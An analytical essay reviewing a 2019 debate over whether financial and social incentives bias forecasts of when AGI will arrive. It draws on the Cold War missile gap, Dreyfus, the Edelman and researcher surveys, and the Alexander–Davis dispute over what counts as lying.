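Taylor said the US Air Force justified building more nuclear weapons by lying about a missile gap, claiming that the Soviet Union had more of these weapons than the United States. The argument was actually about long-range missiles, and mostly about how many the Soviet Union would have in a few years. The missile gap was therefore largely a forecast, which makes it a better comparison with AI timelines than Taylor realised.

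American predictions of Soviet missile strength were far too high. In August 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. By September 1961 they had satellite photographs, and they cut their estimate of the launchers then in place to between 10 and 25. Historians usually put the real number at about four.

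The disagreements between the agencies are better evidence that money affects forecasts than the size of the error is. Air Force intelligence, whose service would get most of the new American missiles, repeatedly argued for higher estimates of Soviet missile numbers than the CIA accepted. The Army and Navy, which were competing with the Air Force for the same budget, argued for lower ones. All of them had access to much the same intelligence, so it is hard to explain why their estimates matched their interests so closely unless those interests influenced them. Taylor doesn't mention this pattern, though it is stronger evidence than anything in her essay.

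The missile gap is a good example for Taylor, but "lie" is the wrong word for it. Some officers may have said things they did not believe. But before the satellites, nobody in Washington had a reliable count of Soviet missiles, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was boasting that his factories turned them out like sausages. The CIA, which did not buy missiles, also estimated far too many. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, and within weeks of his taking office his own defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that it did not exist, which would be strange if he had been part of a deception. Most of the record looks like people settling a real uncertainty in their own favour, which Taylor prefers to call motivated reasoning.

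The history of the missile gap also bears on Taylor's complaint about secrecy, though she didn't discuss the connection. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes, which he would not publish. The withheld evidence was therefore less alarming than the public forecast, whereas in Taylor's story about the unnamed AI organisation, the secret reasons are supposed to make the forecast more alarming. An outsider who knows only that someone is withholding evidence can't tell whether it would make the forecast more or less alarming. But Taylor could fairly reply that belief in the missile gap lasted as long as it did because the people who could have corrected it kept quiet.

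### Hubert Dreyfus

In 1965 Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT, wrote "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" for the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the Air Force. In it he compared AI researchers to alchemists who mistook early successes for progress towards making gold. Taylor summarised Dreyfus as arguing that the techniques popular at the time were insufficient for AGI.

One commenter objected that this makes Dreyfus sound more moderate than he was, because he was arguing against digital computers as such. The commenter was mostly right. Dreyfus did criticise the programs of the day at length, but he also argued that people solve problems with abilities no digital computer could reproduce, such as noticing what matters in a situation without checking every possibility. He concluded that major progress would have to wait for an entirely different kind of machine, and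 that the brain was the only existing prototype.

Taylor quoted an account in which Seymour Papert, one of the leading AI researchers at MIT, dismissed a third of Dreyfus's paper as gossip and accused him of deliberately taking quotations out of context. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, resented seeing RAND's name on "that garbage". Dreyfus remembered colleagues who did not dare to be seen having lunch with him. This hostility would look like a field protecting its promises if Dreyfus had only said that the current methods were limited. But he had also told computer scientists that digital computers could never do the job, and many of them sincerely thought the argument was bad. That claim has held up much worse than his claim about the methods, since the programs that recognised faces and beat the best Go players in the 2010s ran on digital computers.

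None of this excuses the researchers who avoided eating lunch with Dreyfus. Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who openly disagreed with him, thought his colleagues were behaving childishly and made a point of eating with Dreyfus. Taylor called the shunning "anti-whistleblower activity", but the term fits poorly because a whistleblower reveals something that insiders know and outsiders don't. Dreyfus was attacking claims that researchers had made in public and, by most accounts, believed.

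Simon certainly seems to have believed his own predictions. In the same year as the RAND paper, he predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. He was one of the most respected people in the field, and his prediction, which would have counted as a short timeline in the 2019 debate, was badly wrong. Taylor left it out, although it would have helped her case. It shows that Dreyfus was right to doubt the field's dates, even if he was wrong about digital computers.

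The episode doesn't show that anyone changed a forecast to secure funding. American AI research depended heavily on military funding in the 1960s, so Simon's anger about RAND's name could have come from worry about what the generals would think. It could equally have come from a scientist's annoyance at seeing a respected institution publish something he considered rubbish. The episode does show that a critic suffered socially for the criticism, which probably discouraged other critics.

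### Gary Marcus and the tweets

Taylor cited a 2018 Twitter thread as evidence that the field still behaved this way. Marcus had written in 2012 that deep learning was "only part of the larger challenge" of building intelligent machines, because it had no obvious way to make logical inferences or represent causes. Six years later he tweeted an article in which Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, seemed to agree with him, and several researchers gave irritated replies.

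Zachary Lipton, a machine learning professor, told Marcus that saying something louder is not the same as saying it first. He added that it is easy to say X doesn't solve Y, and asked where Marcus's concrete solutions were. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, wrote that he, Bengio and others had long been saying the same thing and, unlike Marcus, were trying to do something about it. Steven Hansen, a research scientist at DeepMind, suggested that Marcus would meet less resistance if he submitted papers to NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, instead of writing for the New Yorker.

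Taylor read this as a rule that nobody may criticise a route to AGI without proposing another. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, read the same tweets as a quarrel about credit, in which the researchers accepted what Marcus was saying but objected to his presenting it as his own discovery. The tweets mostly support Christiano's reading. Lipton's first point and LeCun's first sentence are both about who made the criticism first, and neither man defended deep learning against it.

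After Lipton complained that he had been quoted out of context, Taylor added a note admitting that her phrasing was off and that Lipton publicly agreed with Marcus on the point in question. Her remaining claim was about the effect of the researchers' norms, regardless of when they themselves expected human-level AI.

That was a fair correction, but it leaves the example with little value as evidence. Lipton is also a poor fit for the rule. In 2018 he and Jacob Steinhardt published "Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship", a long complaint about sloppy reasoning and misleading language in their own field's papers. It proposed no new route to AGI, yet plenty of machine-learning researchers took it seriously. The field may tolerate such criticism from insiders but not from Marcus, in which case the rule depends on who the critic is.

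The rule also need not lead to short timelines. Taylor argued that a critic who must bring a solution will bring "another narrative for why AI might come soon", but a critic can propose an alternative and say that it will take fifty years. LeCun had research ideas of his own and did not claim that human-level AI was near. Requiring solutions would favour people with research programmes, and some of them have long timelines.

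Part of Taylor's reading holds up. LeCun's contrast between people who work on the problem and people who "criticize people who don't" is a complaint about criticism itself, regardless of who deserves the credit. Hansen was describing a general perception that Marcus had not used the appropriate channels, which Taylor called "standard guild behavior". One can defend Hansen, since conference reviewers check technical claims in a way that magazine editors can't, but relying on those channels means that the people who decide whether a criticism gets a hearing are the people whose work it criticises. That is worrying, though we can't tell from three tweets how often it happens.

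### The 73% of executives

When Alexander criticised the essay, Taylor replied that most of it argued that there were pressures towards short timelines, and that the survey of tech executives appeared only in the conclusion. But the survey's 73% figure is her only evidence of how many people believed that AGI was near.

The 73% figure almost certainly comes from a survey by the public relations firm Edelman (2019), because the percentage, group and period all match. Edelman questioned 300 executives in technology roles and 1,000 members of the American public in the summer of 2018. It explained "the singularity" to them and asked when they thought the singularity would arrive. They could choose any day now, within five years, within ten years, more than ten years, or never. The 73% is the total for the first three answers.

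The executives weren't asked about AGI by that name. Edelman described the singularity in one place as the point when machines surpass human intelligence, and in another as a superintelligent machine that might eventually follow from a general AI. In its conclusion, it treated AGI, superintelligence and the singularity as the same thing. Taylor's wording was therefore a reasonable reading of a muddled report. If their answer is taken literally, though, the executives were predicting something more extreme than AGI, which makes the answer more surprising and makes it less likely that they had thought about it.

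The other answers suggest that they hadn't. Nearly half of them expected the singularity within five years, and at least 12% chose "any day now". When Edelman asked which technologies count as AI, only 41% of the executives picked neural networks, which deep learning is built on. Edelman remarked that even their knowledge of AI might be limited.

Only 15% of the "tech executives" surveyed held posts such as chief executive or chief technology officer, and half were directors or senior managers. More than a tenth worked at firms with fewer than 25 employees. Edelman's press release for the survey, *Respondents See Benefits but Think AI Will Benefit the Wealthy*, nevertheless describes them as "senior tech executives with a front row seat" on AI. Edelman also disqualified anyone who was among the last to try new technology products, and 81% of those who remained called themselves early adopters.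 People chosen for their enthusiasm about new technology will probably expect it to arrive soon.

The most damaging comparison for Taylor's theory is in the same report. Among the general public, who were not raising money for AI projects, 61% also expected the singularity within ten years. That is twelve percentage points below the executives' figure, so the incentive to raise funds explains at most those twelve points, and the executives' taste for gadgets could explain them instead.

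GovAI (2019), a research group then based at Oxford, found similar optimism with a much more precise question. It defined "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each, and reported that the American public put the likelihood of this within ten years at 54%. The two results aren't directly comparable, since GovAI asked people for a probability and Edelman asked them to pick a period. But the GovAI figure makes it harder to attribute Edelman's result entirely to its talk of singularities. Many Americans with no stake in the matter seemed to expect something like AGI soon, decades before most AI researchers expected it.

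Taylor could still say that the respondents had been duped. Perhaps entrepreneurs and journalists talked up AI for their own reasons, and the public, executives included, believed them. Edelman suggested a more innocent explanation, that the impressive pace of technology leads people to overestimate what it can do. It also quoted the roboticist Murray Shanahan, who said the human brain seems "hard-wired to see intelligence where there is none". We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right, because nobody asked the respondents where they got the idea.

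Christiano didn't believe the figure and offered in the comments to bet against it. Accepting would have been sensible, because the two sides would first have had to agree on who counts as a tech executive and what counts as AGI. Even if Edelman's 73% is an accurate count of the answers it received, Christiano could still have won easily if a new poll had put GovAI's definition to people who actually ran technology companies.

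## Did the pressures of 2019 favour short or long timelines?

Christiano offered to bet against the 73%, but his main objection was that Taylor had the field's prejudices backwards. In his experience, people who complained about deep learning or short timelines got along fine in AI, while academics and most of industry thought much less of anyone who expected AGI within 20 years.

Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, agreed with him in the thread. She wrote that long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers, who associated short ones with hype. Many feared that the field would lose its credibility and funding if the hype collapsed, especially those who remembered the "AI winters", when disappointed funders had abandoned the field. If she was right, money also gave people a reason to name late dates. A professor who may need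 grants for another thirty years has more to lose from a broken promise than a founder who has to excite investors this year.

Jan Kulveit, who worked on AI risk, suggested three further motives for denying that AGI was near. Early dates might agitate the public and bring regulation. They would also force researchers who would rather work on technical problems to think about their responsibility for the results, as some physicists had to after working on nuclear weapons. And anyone who gave an early date risked sounding like a doomsday preacher or a science fiction film. Kulveit said the combined effect of these motives and the ones Taylor described was unclear. He thought the most convenient thing to say was that AGI was very far away but narrow AI would have profound effects, since this makes AI researchers important without obliging them to worry. Taylor's disclaimers came fairly close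 to that position, though this doesn't show that they were wrong.

Christiano and Krakovna described what they had seen, and both worked on safety at companies trying to build AGI. They were well placed to notice other researchers' disdain for the idea, though perhaps a little too ready to see it. Taylor had spent her time among people who worried about AI risk, where a sceptic might well have felt out of place. Both accounts could be accurate, since a professor and a MIRI researcher were trying to impress different people. Alexander pointed out that each side in such disputes tends to feel that it is the one being silenced. He suggested surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying, which would have been much more informative than anecdotes.

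### Taylor's defence of describing one bias

Alexander compared Taylor's essay to one calling the Democratic Party a scam because family loyalty and campaign advertisements bias people towards it, without mentioning that the same influences bias people towards the Republicans. Taylor replied that an essay on one party's marketing can be useful even if it ignores the other party's. She said courts let people argue one side of a case because some cases turn out stronger than others. She couldn't prove that no equally strong case existed for the opposite bias, but finding one would not make the pressures she had described disappear.

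This is a reasonable defence of most of the essay, because someone who finds one source of bias should report it without first looking for all the others. But it doesn't cover the title or the claim that people were "being duped", because both depend on the net effect of all the pressures. One commenter added that if everyone wrote only about their opponents' manipulation, readers would mostly learn to dismiss their opponents, and that thoughtful readers would want to hear about both sides.

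Alexander had also doubted that the motives of businesses revealed much about people at nonprofits. Sarah Constantin, a mathematician who used machine learning in her work, replied in a comment that nonprofits and universities also gain from alarm, because it brings people to them for advice.

Elsewhere in the thread, Constantin described how people in AI were preparing for public enthusiasm to turn into hostility. Some, including her, stuck to applications with solid evidence behind them. Organisations concerned with AI risk were moving into governance, where they could advise regulators during the backlash. Marcus, she said, was establishing himself as a sceptic while running AI businesses, so that investors would still trust him after they stopped trusting everyone else. If she was right about Marcus, Taylor's main technical authority had a financial interest in doubting deep learning.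 That interest doesn't show that Marcus was wrong, just as applying for a grant doesn't show that someone who expects AGI soon is wrong.

Constantin's argument explains alarm about AI better than it explains early dates for AGI. A think tank can attract plenty of attention by warning about surveillance or unemployment without predicting that AGI will arrive by 2035, or at all.

### Did talk of AGI raise money?

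In 2021, during LessWrong's review of posts from 2019, Ben Pace and a user called orthonormal debated whether talk of AGI had raised money for DeepMind and OpenAI. Both companies had said openly that they wanted to build AGI, and both had received a great deal of money. Whether that goal attracted the money depends on what the funders thought they were paying for.

DeepMind's earliest backers included the investor Peter Thiel, whom Hassabis met through the Singularity Summit, a conference for people interested in superhuman AI. Talk of AGI probably helped there. By the time Google bought the company in January 2014, DeepMind could also show a program that had taught itself to play Atari games from screen images. Hassabis did not keep promising that AGI was close, and in December 2018 he told VentureBeat that there was "still much further to go".

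OpenAI's founders were cautious about dates too. When they announced the organisation in 2015, with pledges of $1 billion, they wrote that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach.

Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI on 22 July 2019, eleven days after Taylor published her essay. OpenAI said the money would support it in building AGI. This is good evidence that the stigma Krakovna described did not deter every investor, since one of the world's largest companies publicly backed a project that many professors would have been embarrassed to propose.

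But OpenAI's announcement gave no date for AGI, and the benefits OpenAI offered Microsoft did not depend on when AGI arrived. OpenAI would run its systems on Microsoft's cloud, help develop new computing technology for that cloud, and license some of its "pre-AGI" work, with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling that work.

An email made public in 2024, during the US government's antitrust case against Google, shows another motive. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates on 12 June 2019 that he had at first dismissed the AI laboratories' competition to win at games, but became "very, very worried" when he looked into how far Microsoft was behind Google in training large language models. Much of the published email is blacked out, so he may also have discussed AGI. The readable parts fit Taylor's account of fear of a rival better than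 her account of optimistic fundraising, and Google was in fact ahead.

The record therefore supports a weaker claim than Taylor's. An ambition to build AGI could attract money in 2019, and investors presumably wouldn't have paid for something they didn't expect until 2150. But there is little sign that OpenAI or DeepMind got more money by predicting an earlier date.

| Group in 2019 | Likely pressure on the dates they gave | Evidence |
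|---|---|---|
| Company founders | Earlier, or at least soon enough to interest an investor | Moderate. Microsoft funded a project to build AGI, but OpenAI gave no date and Hassabis was cautious in public |
| Academics | Later, to protect their own reputation and the field's | Moderate. Krakovna and Christiano both reported a stigma, but neither measured it |
| Safety nonprofits | Earlier, to make their work urgent; later, to seem respectable to outsiders | Weak. Taylor relied on private conversations and a general argument about fundraising |
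| Think tanks | Towards importance and danger, with no clear effect on dates | Weak. Constantin argued from what they have to sell |

Opposite pressures may roughly cancel out when they act on one person, but when they act on different groups, they push the groups' views further apart. A donor who listens only to founders, or a student who listens only to professors, then gets one side's bias with nothing to offset it.

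### What surveys can show

AI researchers have long joked that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. The cynical explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make a forecaster's work seem relevant but too far off for anyone to prove the forecast wrong before the forecaster retires. This incentive would discourage both very early and very late dates.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the idea on 95 predictions made since 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39%). Most of the non-experts were writers and amateurs with no research career to protect, so career incentives can't fully explain the pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also checked whether people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.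 Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Their "experts" included people with very different stakes in the answer. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* separated the AGI researchers in MIRI's collection of predictions from the other AI researchers. The most optimistic members of the two groups differed by only about five years, but the least optimistic differed by at least sixty. Futurists were about as optimistic as AGI researchers, and everyone else gave later dates than the AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* reports that the groups' median predictions spanned seventy years.

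These were all statements that people had chosen to publish. Experts who answered a poll in 1973 were much more cautious than the field's loudest voices. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* recounts that Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, asked 63 experts when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Only one chose ten years, 16 chose twenty, and 46 chose fifty or more.

The closest modern equivalent before Taylor's essay was *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The invitation didn't mention the subject, so that people with strong opinions about AGI would not be especially likely to respond. Of the 1,634 researchers invited, 352 responded. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and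 more cheaply than human workers within nine years, and a 50% chance by 2061, 45 years after the survey.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey from September and October 2019, within three months of Taylor's essay. The researchers re-sent a corrected version to some participants the following March. They wrote to 2,652 authors and used the forecasts of 296. Their definition of human-level AI was nearly the same as GovAI's, and easier to meet than the 2016 one because machines did not have to be better at every task. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060. By the standards of the 2019 debate, the typical machine-learning researcher had long timelines, as Krakovna had said.

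If pressure towards early dates was affecting the whole field, it had not led a majority in either survey to expect AGI within 20 years, though these timelines could still have been biased.

### Comparing people with different stakes

If commercial incentives made forecasts earlier, researchers in industry should have given earlier dates than academics. Zhang and colleagues looked for factors that predicted people's answers and found no significant difference between academics and others. In their fullest model, academics gave dates about 19% further away, but a 95% interval calculated from their standard error runs from 16% nearer to 69% further away. The survey therefore can't rule out a substantial effect, although it gives no good evidence of one. Researchers who knew more about AI safety did not give significantly earlier dates either, and their estimated dates were slightly later.

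The wording of the question mattered more. Researchers asked for the year for a given probability gave earlier dates than those asked for the probability for a given year. Zhang and colleagues describe the difference as 57%, but their coefficient of −0.57 is on a logarithmic scale and works out to about 43% fewer years. They also caution that none of their significant results would remain significant after correcting for the number of factors they tested. This one is still fairly credible, because Grace and colleagues had seen the same effect in 2016.

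Grace and colleagues found an even larger effect when they asked some researchers when all occupations would be fully automatable, instead of when machines would do every task better and more cheaply. The two questions are nearly equivalent, but the forecast rose from 45 years to 122. Forecasts also differed by where researchers had been undergraduates, with a combined forecast of 30 years for those who had studied in Asia and 74 for those who had studied in North America. It's hard to think of a difference in funding that would explain this 44-year gap. A bias of ten or fifteen years from incentives would be easy to miss among effects this large.

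Earlier surveys had compared groups with different interests more directly. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. Attendees of AGI conferences gave a median of 2040 for a 50% chance of human-level AI, compared with 2050 for those on a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, noted in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 respondents came from that list. He expected experts who didn't work on AGI to be more cautious, and in his own survey they were. The AI researchers gave a median of 2061 and the roboticists 2065.

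The results so far seem to support Taylor, since the people who had staked the most on AGI expected it soonest. But Walsh also surveyed readers of an online article about a poker-playing program, and *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) gives their median as 2039, almost exactly the same as that of the people at the AGI conferences. These readers had no AI institute to fund, so a financial motive doesn't explain their optimism, just as it doesn't explain the optimism of the American public in the Edelman and GovAI surveys.

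A clear gap between two groups' forecasts would not show which group was biased. If founders say 2035 and academics say 2060, the founders could be 25 years too early, the academics 25 years too late, or both partly wrong. As with the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, selection or better knowledge could explain the difference as easily as incentives could. AI Impacts suggested that the bias from selecting optimists was probably no larger than the gaps between groups, and that part of each gap might be excessive pessimism among the people who were not selected. But the gaps limit the size of the bias only if the groups don't share one. Comparing founders with academics would not detect hype that had made both groups ten years too optimistic.

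The 2016 researchers had also predicted when machines would reach particular milestones, such as beating the best poker players, and these forecasts can be checked against events. They implied that about 3.9 milestones would happen by the start of 2022, and Zhang and colleagues counted two. The 2019 forecasts implied 1.65, and one happened. Both sets of forecasts were too optimistic, but by margins small enough to be chance. The two milestones that happened, the poker victory and one involving Atari games, came earlier than the 2016 researchers' median dates. This is too little evidence to establish a bias in either direction.

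### Do laboratory leaders still give earlier dates?

By 2025 the leaders of some AI companies were much more willing to give dates. That March, Anthropic told the White House it expected systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel prizewinners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. At about the same time, Hassabis estimated that AGI was five to ten years away.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) that the median superforecaster on its panel expected AGI in 2047, assuming it arrives this century, while the panel's AI experts gave 2050. Superforecasters are people with unusually good forecasting records. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), they mostly earned the title by predicting geopolitical events, so they have little to gain from AI hype but also no special knowledge of what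 the laboratories are doing. If having a career in AI made people name early dates, we would expect the experts' date to be earlier than the superforecasters', but it was three years later.

These dates and Anthropic's are about two decades apart, as Taylor's theory predicts. But the institute required AI to beat the top tenth of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, while Anthropic was talking about most disciplines. The last few occupations could take years. Surveys also go out of date quickly. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* took its headline from the survey of 2,778 researchers by Grace and colleagues, who collected the answers in October 2023, long before the leaders made these predictions.

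80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a 2025 review, accepts that company leaders are optimists who want to raise money. But it argues against ignoring them, because they see the next generation of systems before anyone else and, though too optimistic, have been among the most accurate about recent progress. It guesses that progress will be slower than they expect, perhaps by only a few years. This is sensible, but it is still a guess about how much their forecasts reflect bias rather than knowledge.

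The leaders also don't all favour short timelines. LeCun ran AI research at Meta for years while insisting that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, even as Meta spent billions of dollars on them. He left in late 2025 to start a company based on a different approach, and his opinion of language models is now part of his pitch to investors.

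## Was it fair to call it a scam?

Alexander objected to Taylor's vocabulary before he discussed the direction of the bias. He was wary of using "lie" and "scam" for people who honestly report biased beliefs. He asked her to imagine him calling her a liar who was trying to scam her readers, then backing down to saying that she probably had some bias, as everyone does. He expected this to offend her, and he thought she was doing the same thing to the people she criticised.

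The complaint was reasonable, since Taylor accused people of fraud in her title and mostly took the accusation back in her disclaimers. But she didn't see this as a retreat, because she thought a scam could work without anyone consciously intending it.

### The Madoff comparison

Taylor's example was Bernard Madoff, the New York financier whose investment firm collapsed in December 2008. Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying clients who withdrew their money with other clients' deposits and sending everyone statements that showed profits from trades he had never made. Taylor argued that such a scheme works the same way even if the person running it has fooled himself. The deposits eventually run out, and the remaining clients lose their savings.

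This is right from the victim's side. The earlier calculation of how far an outsider should believe an organisation that announces AGI is near did not include the leaders' self-knowledge. Davis later took a similar approach to truth-telling in *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!*, using sender–receiver games, in which one player sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and the other sees only the signal and has to act on it. A misleading signal harms the second player just as much if the first one was sincere.

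A LessWrong user called Quanticle replied that Madoff was a bad example because he had confessed. In March 2009 Madoff pleaded guilty to eleven felonies and told the court he had known that what he was doing was criminal. His scheme would also have been very hard to run without knowing it, since somebody had to invent the trades and print the statements. A forecaster can move a predicted date from 2050 to 2030 without forging anything. But the confession also helps Taylor a little, because Madoff said that when he began he believed the scheme would end shortly and that he would be able to get his clients out of it. He may have been deceiving himself about how long the fraud would last, even though he knew it was fraud.

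Quanticle also objected that people stop speaking when they expect to be punished for honest mistakes. This is the usual argument for a presumption of good faith, which means assuming that people who are wrong believe what they say until there is evidence that they don't. This presumption matters more in forecasting than in most activities, because almost everyone who names a year for AGI will be wrong. If critics treat those errors as fraud, careful people will probably go quiet first, leaving the most confident ones to keep talking.

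But the presumption only covers a forecaster's honesty. An outsider can assume that the unnamed organisation is sincere and still give its secret evidence very little weight. Taylor could have made her argument about secrecy, the best part of her essay, without accusing anyone of lying.

Davis defended Taylor's title by comparing it to that of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay "The Two-Party Swindle", which argued that American voters' loyalty to one party distracts them from the interests that politicians of both parties share. That kind of swindle doesn't need anyone to plan it. Rationalists who could accept Yudkowsky's use of "swindle" could presumably accept Taylor's use of "scam".

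The comparison shows that Taylor was using the word in a way her readers had seen before. But few of Yudkowsky's readers were politicians, while Taylor's included people who worked on AI risk and expected AGI soon. She also opened with a particular organisation and a colleague who called its claim a lie. It was natural for readers to look for a culprit, as Vaniver did.

### Alexander's case for a narrow definition

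In "Against Lie Inflation", Alexander defended a narrow definition of lying as knowingly saying something false. Taylor preferred a wide definition that also covers misleading others through motivated reasoning. Philosophers have mostly favored the narrow one. According to Fallis (2015), the traditional definition requires a speaker to believe that a statement is false and to intend someone else to believe it. Many philosophers have since dropped the second condition because of bald-faced lies, which the speaker doesn't expect anyone to believe. With or without the second condition, a researcher who sincerely gives too early a date is not lying.

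Alexander began with a friend who told him she had abused her boyfriend. She had cried when he refused to do her favours, which made him feel guilty. She defined abuse as anything that makes a partner feel bad about setting boundaries. Alexander's main objection was that nearly everyone has done this at some point, so a person who hears that somebody is abusive would learn nothing about whether to avoid them. He thought "lie" would become just as uninformative if it covered unconscious bias, because everyone is biased.

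He also expected the wide definition to make people angrier. He said he was willing to listen to someone who suggested he might be biased, but if they called him a liar, he would get defensive and be less likely to change his mind. Under the wide definition, a critic who would otherwise write a post about possible biases in AI forecasting would use the same evidence to accuse the forecasters of fraud.

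Alexander's third argument was that broadening the word "liar" would help real liars. If it also covered ordinary people who got carried away, swindlers could hide among them. Someone would still have to decide which cases of motivated reasoning were bad enough to count, and he expected people to decide this with more motivated reasoning, calling their opponents liars and blaming their friends' errors on human weakness.

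Quillette's *The Boy Who Inflated the Concept of 'Wolf'* (2019), published five months before Taylor's essay, makes a similar argument with a revised fable. In its version, dozens of shepherd boys stretch the word "wolf" to cover lesser threats, whereas the original has one boy who invents wolves. The villagers stop coming in both versions.

The argument about information is strong against a definition that covers all bias, but Taylor had not proposed one. She later wrote that a lie requires some intention, even a subconscious one, which excludes honest mistakes, at least in principle. Alexander's worry about who would draw the line is harder to answer, because nobody can reliably detect a subconscious intention.

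Ben Hoffman, a blogger who took part in the same arguments, had a different reason to doubt that calling people liars would help. He wrote in *Alarm fatigue vs systematic critique* (2019) that shouting "this person is blatantly lying" helps catch an occasional bad actor, but that when motivated reasoning spreads by itself from person to person, critics should raise the alarm about procedures and concepts. His example was the television in his childhood home, which exposed him to messages from highly paid professionals. People treat such a source as reliable in some situations and act as though everybody knows it isn't in others.

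An investor may joke about founders' promises over dinner and still put a founder's date for AGI into a spreadsheet the next morning. Calling the founder a liar won't help much, since the investor already half believes it. It would be more useful to ask how the date got into the spreadsheet and whether anyone checked it. Taylor's essay contains a good deal of this sort of criticism, such as her account of how rules about who may criticise AI research can distort what everyone else hears, but its title drew readers' attention to dishonesty instead.

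### Davis's reply

Davis answered that autumn with "Maybe Lying Doesn't Exist". He said that he too tended to frown on the wide use of "lie", but that Alexander had given bad reasons for rejecting it. Davis argued that a man who misleads people who trust him, and could reasonably have avoided it, is deceptive however angry the word makes him. His anger might be a reason to keep quiet about him, but it could not be a reason to change what counts as a lie, just as the discomfort of a medical diagnosis doesn't change what disease a patient has.

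Alexander worried that an accuser could prove that someone lied in the wide sense and then demand the punishment for lying in the narrow sense. Davis replied that a guilty person can use the same ambiguity to present a real lie as a lesser fault. He quoted Ruby Bloom, who had worked at a company where staff told clients that nonexistent features existed and that other clients were already using them. When Bloom objected, a colleague explained that nobody wants to be first, "so you have to say that." Bloom thought his colleagues told themselves that this wasn't lying. Davis found it odd for people who cared about accuracy to worry about "lie inflation" but not "lie deflation".

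Davis's most ambitious suggestion was that lying, narrowly defined as requiring conscious intent, might be unusual. He borrowed an invented word, "zaxlebax", from the philosopher Roderick Long, who defined it as a metallic sphere, like the Washington Monument. The monument is a stone obelisk, so anyone who uses the word accepts a false belief along with it. Davis thought "lying" might have the same defect, because people define it by conscious intent, but the cases they usually have in mind may be people saying convenient things without checking them.

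Davis cited a 2014 essay in which Alexander himself had called it a lie when a politician misused a statistic about how often his opponent voted with President Obama. Davis asked how Alexander could know that the politician had done it consciously.

This shows that even a defender of the narrow definition doesn't always use it, but it doesn't show that conscious lying is rare. Davis said that arguing for the rarity of conscious lying was beyond the scope of his essay. Alexander replied that many guilty criminals say they are innocent, that they seem to be lying, and that this matters a great deal. The example of Bloom's colleagues doesn't clearly support Davis either, since they knew the features did not exist and only avoided calling what they were doing lying.

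In *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, Davis moved on to statements that mislead people without being literal lies. One example was the claim that "everybody knows" something, which a speaker can use to make a belief look more widely shared than it is, or to silence someone who is telling people something they don't know. He felt "lie" was a strange word for this. But "everybody knows AGI is close" could do more to start a social proof cascade than a false statement about a particular experiment.

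Alexander recognised that people can do a lot of damage without lying in his sense. In *Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media*, a later defence of his view that news organisations rarely lie, he discussed a Fox News story about Senator Rand Paul's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The headline was technically true, because Paul had made the claims, but Fox reported them without challenging them. The headline writer did not lie under a narrow definition, but that doesn't make the story trustworthy.

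### Are definitions tools?

Alexander replied in the comments that an appeal to consequences is a fallacy only when the question is one of fact. If someone proposes to build a house on a cliff, he argued, it is sensible to object that the house might fall down. He compared language to a programming language in which every line has to end with a semicolon. Even if there is an excellent logical reason for the rule, the designers should drop it if programmers keep forgetting the semicolons and crashing their programs. People designed words too, he argued, and the facts don't fully determine where one word's meaning ends and another's begins, so people can choose definitions that cause less confusion and do less damage when someone makes a mistake.

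Alexander said people can deceive intentionally, deceive unintentionally, or be completely honest, but there are only two short labels for these three situations, "lie" and "not a lie". He used "lie" only for intentional deception, mainly because he thought most people did so, while Taylor grouped both kinds of deception together. Alexander agreed that unintentional deception was very bad, but pointed out that "bias" already covered it and that rationalists had a whole community devoted to overcoming it.

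Davis was furious and accused Alexander of "motivatedly" pretending not to understand points that Davis had already explained at length. Alexander denied the charge and offered it as further evidence against building claims about other people's secret motives into the language. The exchange went much as "Against Lie Inflation" would predict, but it was a single case, and the two men's quarrel was older than Taylor's essay. In his memoir, *A Hill of Validity in Defense of Meaning*, Davis describes his objections to an earlier Alexander essay about redefining gender categories, which he thought had become the community's party line.

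The two later had what Davis called a good conversation, and he planned to explain why some appeals to consequences, including the one about semicolons, were acceptable. This narrows the disagreement considerably, because both men could then reject a definition that makes people misunderstand each other. Davis objected to changing a definition because an accurate word hurts. When Wei Dai, another LessWrong user, asked about the word "danger", Davis granted that nobody can say exactly how dangerous something must be before the word applies, but avoiding the word because it is frightening doesn't make anyone safer.

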